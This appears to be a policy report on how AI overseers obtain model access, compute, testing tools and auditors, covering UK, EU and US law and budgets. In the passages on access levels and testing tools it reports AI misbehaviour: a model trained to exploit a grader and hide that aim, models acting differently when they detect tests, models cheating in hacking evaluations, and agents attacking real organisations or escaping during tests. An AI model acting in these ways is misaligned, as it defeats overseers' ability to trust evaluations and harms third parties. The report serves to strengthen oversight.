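Cooling-off rules influence officials well before they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) examined a federal restriction that applies only above a certain salary. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and close contact with well-paying industries, about a third of the officials affected gave up roughly 5% of their potential pay to stay below that level. Their agencies also issued fewer and less costly rules. Industry job prospects clearly mattered to these officials, so a long ban on all AI work could put off the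 people an overseer needs. Under a better rule, someone who led a review of a company could not join it for six to twelve months, but would be paid for the wait and could work elsewhere. At a salary of £145,000, six months' pay would cost £72,500.

Mixed teams make it harder for reviewers to do private favours. An overseer can put a former laboratory engineer on a team with a career investigator and someone from a university, require two of them to sign any decision to close an inquiry, and record disagreements. It should also change the lead reviewer for each company every few years. These steps would have made the patent examiners' favours much easier to spot.

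None of this protects an overseer from its own government. To do that, a legislature can give the director a fixed term, require the government to publish its reasons for any dismissal, and require test results to be published by default, with a named official responsible for each redaction. A bill before Congress in mid-2026 would have written CAISSI's role into law. This would have made the centre harder to get rid of and more attractive to recruits, according to Transformer, but it would not by itself have kept Burns in the job.

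Personnel records often show signs of trouble before a case fails. These include candidates withdrawing because an offer takes too long, senior technical posts staying vacant for more than six months, staff leaving for a company soon after closing an inquiry into it, and recusals that leave nobody qualified to review a major release. Signs of political interference include a run of acting directors, test results that arrive after the decision they were meant to inform, and published reports that cover only foreign companies.

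## Obtaining information and access to models

A regulator with good engineers can do little if the firm decides what those engineers see. An overseer can ask for information, require regular reports, demand particular documents, question staff, visit premises, test the models itself, or station its own people inside the firm. Most AI laws give overseers only some of these powers.

### Voluntary access in Britain

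Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. This worked well for a while. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only non-American government body to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

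By September, AISI was losing that access. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not offered AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The US government seems to have been involved, because in October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). AISI was no worse at testing in September than it had been in April, but it had no right to the models.

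The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had called for such a right in July. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system but had not ruled out legislation. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the missing power among ten gaps in British AI law.

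A British statute could not override an American order to withhold a model. But it could forbid the developer from selling an untested model in Britain, which would give the developer a reason to seek permission from the US government.

### Reports required by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also send the state a confidential summary every quarter of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and found these differences:

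| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | No |

Each state would benefit from copying what the other has, but neither gets the data behind developers' summaries or any independent way to check them. If a developer writes that its internal agents are unlikely to sabotage its work, the official reading the summary can't tell whether the developer ran 50 tests or 50,000.

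### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep, or any other information needed to assess its compliance. A request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

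If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the evaluation.

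As a next step, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, refusing a request for information and denying access to a model. Christoph gave a maximum of 1% for the last two, but the current legal text contains no such limit. Under a 1% maximum, a provider that expected its records to lead to a 3% fine would lose less by withholding them.

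### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. It sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

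Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Those companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

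Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that some of the most advanced developers had received requests, while others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), it emerged in October that the two companies had received requests about agents that hacked outside organisations, after the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

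According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request before it imposes a fine. Article 101 does not itself require the second request, but a developer that wants to delay could wait for it.

The topics were sensible, but asking a company how it protects its models encourages it to give a polished description of its policies. The AI Office could instead ask for records, which are harder to embellish, such as a list of everyone who could copy the model on a given date, the last three reports from people hired to break in, and the recommendations from outside testers that the company rejected.

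### Subpoenas, interviews and inspections

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a much older power, the subpoena. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it does not have to prove that a model exceeds some compute threshold. But the ban is mainly about how companies treat consumers, so it may not apply to a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. If a company refuses to comply with a demand for information, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

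Interviews can reveal what documents omit, such as why a team abandoned a test. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not expressly let the Commission question staff or search offices, although the Digital Services Act gives it both powers over large platforms. The AI Office can inspect sites when the same company makes both a model and the AI system built on it, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). This power would cover a developer's own chatbot, but not a model it only licenses to others.

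When agents have replaced the employees an inspector would question, questioning the agents is a poor substitute, because a model's explanation of its actions can leave out their real cause. An inspector should instead secure the original logs of the agents' actions before anyone can edit them.

### What each level of access reveals

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues distinguished evaluators who can only query a model from those who can examine its internal workings. They treated access to training and deployment records as a separate category, because even full access to a model does not show how the company made it.

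| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | Dangerous behaviour, if the evaluator happens to find a request that triggers it |
| Internal activity and weights | Trace how the model reaches an answer, alter its internal activity, retrain it | Abilities that the model's safeguards hide, and signs that it recognises a test |
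| Training records and staff | Read the data, code and internal test results, and question engineers | Where a behaviour came from, and what the company knew about it |

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the level of access can matter. Researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from an automated grader, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and to conceal that aim. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. One failure is weak evidence of how often query-only testing misses a problem, but most outsiders get only query access.

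Internal access can also help evaluators assess models that behave better when tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some cases. An evaluator who could only query the model could not have run that check. However, these methods need scarce experts, and finding no problems does not prove that a model is safe.

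The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the EU demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on. Evaluators can also ask to change the model's internal state as it works, and they may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

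The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. With those logs, the provider could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The formal decision must specify what access the Commission wants, and that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Officials therefore need technical advice before they draft the decision. Outside experts can help, but the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the most experienced testers.

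### Inspectors who stay

A resident inspector can watch a model change over time, while a visiting evaluator sees it only during the visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. The plant must give them an office and the same physical access as its regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

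American bank supervisors also keep examiners at the largest banks. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase when traders in one unit lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the unit's figures out of regular reports and that the examiners had not noticed. In 2013, supervisors from other countries reviewed the agency and suggested moving examiners out of the banks, partly to protect the examiners' independence.

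The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two evaluators at each of eight developers would have a modest basic cost of $5.6 million a year, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a person.

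Two people could not monitor 30,000 agents just by being in the office, so they would need the right to search the agents' logs, attend meetings about releases and see new models before the company starts relying on them internally. Like other lead reviewers, they should rotate between companies, and they should report to a colleague who doesn't share an office with the company's staff.

### Systems the overseer does not know about

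A regulator can't use even a strong right to demand information if it doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Kwon and Casper found this problem most serious with internal deployment, when a company uses an AI system only within its own organisation. A model used only to write its developer's code or design its next model doesn't produce the complaints, news coverage and independent tests that follow a public release. It may also have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than the public version.

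The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to discover that the developer had a model covered by the law. The bill would also ban developers that do not comply from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore refuse to cooperate and keep using its model internally for years.

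The California and New York laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" within the company, but do not define "extensively". Officials will learn from New York's register which developers to ask, but not which internal models those developers have.

Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most internal use by developers, because it can apply to a company that puts a system into service for its own use. No court has tested that reading. Even if it is right, providers must submit detailed reports on a model only when they place it on the market, so for internal models the AI Office would mostly receive general safety policies and reports of serious incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a similar doubt about models that escape during testing.

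Gradual change is another way for an internal model to avoid scrutiny. Suppose a developer must report any update that improves a model's performance by 5%. It makes 60 updates between quarterly reports, each improving performance by 1%. The total improvement is

1.01⁶⁰ − 1 ≈ 82%

but no single update has to be reported. Under both the EU's code of practice and the state laws, developers have a good deal of freedom to decide which changes are important enough to report. A better rule would measure change since the last full assessment.

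Kwon and Casper suggest applying rules according to what an internal system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well, but regulators would still depend on the company's description of the system. A threshold for the total compute used to run the system would be easier to verify but would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. A sensible compromise is for regulators to register every internal model above a compute threshold, then use the company's answers about each model's purpose to decide which ones to examine.

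Regulators also need sources that the company doesn't control. Cloud providers and data centre operators can reveal unusually large compute use, and employees can reveal what it is for. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. It also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained about the EU learning from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

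AI-run firms that only use other companies' models can be just as hard for regulators to detect. An insurer might let AI agents settle more and more claims over a year without launching a product that a regulator would notice.

### Access for independent researchers

Outside researchers can find problems that an overseer has no time to look for. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Vetted researchers can also obtain private data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data.

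A national regulator reviews each application for access to private data and sends the request to the company. Within 15 days, the company can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request.

The system has been slow. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, but the vetting process for private data opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. That month, the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

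Article 40 should apply to ChatGPT's search service from the end of December 2026. Researchers could then ask for data on the risks the service creates for its users. They would not gain a right to test unreleased models or inspect weights, and the AI Act has no equivalent scheme for researchers. Governments could create one by adapting Article 40's vetting process and requiring tighter security for access to models.

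### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about these powers. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that models, training methods and evaluations can be valuable trade secrets, and that an overseer could leak them through a security breach or a public-records request. Theft of model weights is especially serious because the developer can't recall every copy.

Evaluators can study a model without taking its weights away. Casper, Ezell and colleagues proposed interfaces that let evaluators run tests on a model's internal activity while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Evaluators could also work in a secure room at the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for companies, governments and evaluators to agree on common rules for such access, to guard against theft and tampering.

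Legal restrictions can protect companies' confidential information. The EU regulation requires outside experts to follow security procedures and keep what they learn confidential. If the Commission brings a case, only named outside lawyers and specialists can see documents containing other companies' secrets on the accused provider's behalf. For up to three years after the investigation ends, they must tell the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor.

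These precautions cannot eliminate the risk of a leak, and an overseer with weak security should not hold weights at all. These risks are a good reason to test models on the developer's premises rather than refuse testing.

### When nobody can read what arrives

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurised coolant. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the regulator had known about symptoms of the leak but had not recognised how serious they were.

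An AI overseer could miss a warning just as easily. Christoph worries that the EU's rules might produce paperwork that satisfies the law without telling anyone much about safety. Even sampling the right records takes a lot of staff time. Suppose one in 2,000 of a firm's agent transcripts shows a serious breach. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an official must read a random sample of n transcripts, where

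1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ = 0.95

which gives n of about 6,000. At five minutes each, that is 500 hours of reading, or more than 12 weeks for one person.

An overseer should ask for a small sample of the firm's records before demanding the full set, and have one of the firm's engineers explain what each field means. It should also require the full set in a format its own software can search. Otherwise, the firm could comply by supplying a million log entries as scanned pages, which the overseer couldn't use.

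## Providing computing power and shared testing tools

Searching a million log entries takes computing power as well as software. An overseer also needs computing power to repeat the tests a firm relies on and to run its own evaluations.

Analysing records is often the cheapest of these tasks. Suppose an overseer obtains the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags in a week, and each is 50,000 tokens long. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token. At $1 per million tokens, a model could read all the transcripts for $5,000. People taking five minutes per transcript would need more than 8,000 hours. Tests of agents cost more, because an agent can work on one task for hours. An agent may also fail a task once and then succeed, so evaluators have to run each task several times.

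### How the budget changes the result

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. Two 2026 AISI studies found that this limit can determine how capable a model appears to be.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, the institute and the security company Irregular gave private hacking tasks to models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

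In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models were tested on all seven. They raised the budgets, let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit new answers after a first attempt. The table gives the average gains of six models on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

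| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
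| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra compute raised scores on the two software benchmarks only a little because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores also rose little, despite a tiny usual budget, so extra compute doesn't help everywhere. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, however, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores understated what the models could do.

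AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

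An overseer that can't afford long tests will therefore underestimate how capable models are and how quickly they are improving. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours. An evaluator using 2.5 million tokens would clear a model that an evaluator using 50 million would find to be over the limit. A criminal group with more money than the evaluator could then find abilities the evaluator had missed. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

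These results have limits. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs outside cybersecurity, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker often gets similar feedback, because an attack either works or fails, but someone asking for medical advice usually doesn't.

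MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off in every release period it examined. Overseers can therefore stop adding compute once a model's score stops rising. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" in this way. Until an overseer knows where scores level off, it should publish its token limit beside every score.

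### Why the bill grows

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared hacking and software tasks and found that the tokens an agent needs are roughly proportional to

(time a skilled person would need)ᵃ

where a is between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every 4.7 months, which is about 5.9 times a year. To test models at the limit of their ability, an evaluator would then need between 5.9⁰·⁷ ≈ 3.5 and 5.9 times as many tokens per task each year. The price of a token would have to fall by 71 to 83% a year to keep the cost level. Two models released in spring 2026 improved faster than that trend.

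The cost is still modest for short tasks. In its March study, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which almost any national overseer could afford.

Longer tasks can cost far more. In a test by Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks. If AISI's most expensive attempt used all 50 million tokens, its tokens cost at most $1.20 per million, and at that rate a billion would cost $1,200. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $600,000 per model. Testing 48 new models a year, the number used earlier to estimate the AI Office's workload, would cost $28.8 million, about five times the $5.7 million that IFP allowed for all of CAISSI's compute.

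An overseer can reduce this bill by running only as many attempts as it needs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97%. The saving would probably be smaller with only five planned attempts per task. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

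### Shares of public machines

Governments can reserve part of a public supercomputer for their overseers. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, to 20 times its 2025 capacity by 2030. It also guaranteed AISI a dedicated share to use as AISI chooses. It did not give the share's size, and the trade body techUK thought the plans for allocating compute needed more detail.

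The size of the allocation matters a great deal. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest of these machines, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Running all year, it would supply about 48 million chip-hours, so a 5% share would be 2.4 million. A recent UKRI funding call offered only 2 million hours across all applicants, with at most 150,000 per project. The standard 10,000-hour grant for new users equals less than two hours on the whole of Isambard-AI.

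Most American and European programmes also allocate computing time by application. The National Science Foundation's pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, gives researchers computing time contributed by federal agencies and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The EU helps fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC partnership. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI. Both programmes have enough capacity for an overseer, but an investigator with an urgent case can't wait for the next call for proposals. A fixed share like AISI's would serve the AI Office and CAISI better.

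An overseer can use a public supercomputer to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to do its own research, but it cannot run Claude or GPT there unless the developer hands over the weights. As an example of such research, the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project by Geodesic Research and AISI that built models from scratch to learn whether stories about deceptive AI affect how a model behaves.

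A public machine is also the safest place to analyse confidential records. An overseer that sent OpenAI's internal logs to Claude would be giving them to a competitor. It could instead run an open-weight model on the public machine. AISI reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well in its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for reading transcripts, an open-weight model should be good enough to sort them.

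Chip time on such machines may also be cheap. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that one company runs models on Isambard-AI at 90 to 95% below the cost of other leading providers. The university operates the machine, so it has an interest in promoting it. Taxpayers had also already paid for the hardware.

### Buying access or using the firm's

An overseer can also pay the market price for access to a closed model. It can then choose when and how long to test, without asking the developer for a favour. But the developer's servers receive every question, which makes it harder to keep tests secret. A standard account also has safeguards that may block dangerous requests, so tests show what an ordinary customer can get from the model, which may be much less than the model can do.

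The overseer depends on the developer's computers to test unreleased models and versions without safeguards. This costs the overseer little, but it gives the developer a reason to keep tests short, since shorter tests are cheaper and tend to produce lower scores for dangerous abilities. The overseer should therefore set the token budget and have the right to continue testing while scores are rising. After release, it should also repeat a random sample of the harmless tasks through an account the developer doesn't recognise. A large difference between the two sets of results would suggest that the developer had supplied a different model or set-up for the original tests.

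| Source of compute | Best use | Cost to the overseer | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of a public machine | Records, open-weight models, research | Low once the machine exists | High, but the government can cut the share | High |
| Access at market price | Spot checks of released models | $10 to more than $1,000 per attempt | High for released models | The developer can see the questions |
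| The tested firm's computers | Unreleased models and internal activity | Low | Low, unless the overseer controls the budget | Depends on the firm not logging the tests |

An overseer of model developers needs all three. One that only checks how an insurer uses AI could manage with the first two.

### Why one tool can serve many overseers

Compute is of little use without software to run the tests. AISI developed Inspect for this purpose and released it for free in May 2024. Evaluators use it to set tasks for a model, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

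AISI maintains the testing software Inspect with British public money, and more than 240 people have contributed code to it. According to AISI, Apollo Research gave up its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Other governments also use Inspect, and METR has built its testing platform on it.

Inspect is close to what economists call a public good. One overseer can use it without leaving less for the others, and nobody has to pay to use it. Private funders tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose a testing tool costs £2 million to build and would save each of ten overseers £500,000. Together they would save £5 million, but none would save enough to justify building it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay.

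A company could build the tool and charge £400,000 for a licence. That would exclude a small regulator that would save only £100,000 by using it, even though an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Overseers are also fewer and poorer than AI developers, so a company selling to both has more reason to build what developers want.

AISI could justify paying for Inspect because it needed the software for its own use. It has less reason to build tools it would not use, such as tests of whether an insurer's agents reject valid claims. Governments that want those tools will have to fund them separately.

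Secret test questions, unlike software, can become less useful with use, because they may leak into training data each time an evaluator runs them on a developer's servers. A model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is, and one trained on questions about dangerous behaviour may look safer than it is. Overseers should therefore share the software with everybody but keep the most important questions within a small group.

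### Other shared platforms

NIST (2026) has started a programme called AITE that keeps its test data secret. Organisations such as hospitals and laboratories can contribute data and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. NIST maintains the system with public money. It began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and how fast it grows depends on capacity. The first tests cover quantum devices, genetic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*, so an overseer can't yet use AITE to find out whether a model is dangerous. Participation is voluntary, and a leading developer may not want to hand over a model even though NIST promises to protect submitted models as sensitive government information.

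The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with about $9 million from the National Science Foundation, lets researchers study the internal activity of large open-weight models on shared computers. Universities therefore do not each have to buy their own machines. An overseer could use it to train staff in methods they would later use on a closed model at the developer's premises.

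Non-profits also supply some tools. Ai2, an American research institute, released a free testing workbench that continues its earlier effort to standardise test set-ups. According to Ai2's *olmo-eval*, different groups had been giving the same model the same benchmark in different ways, and others often couldn't reproduce their results. A regulator could use a common set-up to check whether two developers' scores are comparable.

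### Secure environments for closed models

Evaluating a closed model often means keeping both the developer's weights and the overseer's test questions secret. A secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts data even while programs are using it, can protect both. The developer loads the model, the overseer loads the test, and each can check in advance which program will run. Only the agreed results leave the enclave. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such hardware, so a developer might reasonably insist that the computer also be kept on guarded premises.

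National statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse confidential tax or health records in a controlled environment, and staff check the results before releasing them. A similar shared facility for AI models could serve a competition authority, a privacy regulator and a court's technical expert without each building its own. Public money would probably have to cover the fixed cost, with users paying for the compute they use. NIST (2026) announced a research collaboration in March on testing methods that meet the needs of developers, data owners and evaluators.

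### Pooling work among institutes

National institutes can also divide up the testing. AISI says its first test suites took thousands of hours to build, and a second country gains little by repeating all of that work. In 2025, institutes from several countries tested agents together, looking at fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. That month, AISI and CAISSI also published their joint test of Kimi K3, which found that the Chinese model was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.

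Each institute pays for its own part, so a country can benefit without contributing much. Pooling also means that a mistake in a shared test will mislead every institute that uses it. At least one institute should therefore check each important result with a test it developed separately.

### When a company builds the test

CAISSI has turned to a private company for some of its tests. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. CAISSI chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use.

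The partnership gave CAISSI a test that it might have struggled to build on a $10 million budget. Scale also kept the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them. Under American law, the government can't pay its partner in this kind of research agreement, so Scale had to fund its share from other sources.

But Scale has conflicts of interest. Meta, which develops models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, and Scale has sold training data to other developers. Nothing suggests that these ties affected DualChem, but an overseer should not have to rely on the assurances of a company that tests models made by its part-owner and customers.

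Scale told FedScoop that it could easily build similar tests in any area the government wants. CAISI could lose the ability to test models if it accepted that offer without developing its own skills and Scale then raised its prices or left the business. CAISI should have its own copy of the questions, answers and scoring software, and the right to change them without Scale's permission. It should also rerun part of each test itself and forbid Scale from using the questions in any training data it sells.

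### Tools without people to run them

A small regulator can download Inspect in minutes, but finding the people needed to run it safely is harder. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so a score from such a test means little until somebody has looked at how the model got it. AISI has released other tools that help evaluators follow an agent's steps, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual step was clever or dishonest.

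A week later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI disclosed that agents had tried a hacking task 122 times and had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in ten of those runs. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A regulator with two engineers and no security team might not have known about such an incident until the victims reported it.

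The testing software needs a lot of supporting work. The guide AISI published in June 2026 has separate parts on isolating dangerous tests, controlling what researchers spend on outside models, giving researchers a place to work, and running large models on supercomputers. Supercomputers also need their own staff, and the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI has a team of about 35, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. A regulator with only a few engineers should probably have them design tests for its own industry and pay a larger institute to run the dangerous ones.

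## Relying on private auditors

A regulator that cannot hire enough testers can require AI companies to hire private auditors instead. Private auditors can offer higher salaries than the civil service, and the AI company pays for the audits, so the regulator does not have to wait for a bigger budget. American lawmakers who favour this approach also expect auditors to keep up better with the technology, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

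But an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. An audit's usefulness therefore depends on who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and publish, and who checks the work. Some of the best evidence on these choices comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Originally, each plant chose and paid a private firm to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random were under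 new rules, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants in the old system paid their auditors an average of 24,000 rupees, less than the usual cost of taking the required samples. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

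The engineers also visited some plants in the old system to see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

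The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to 5–6% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

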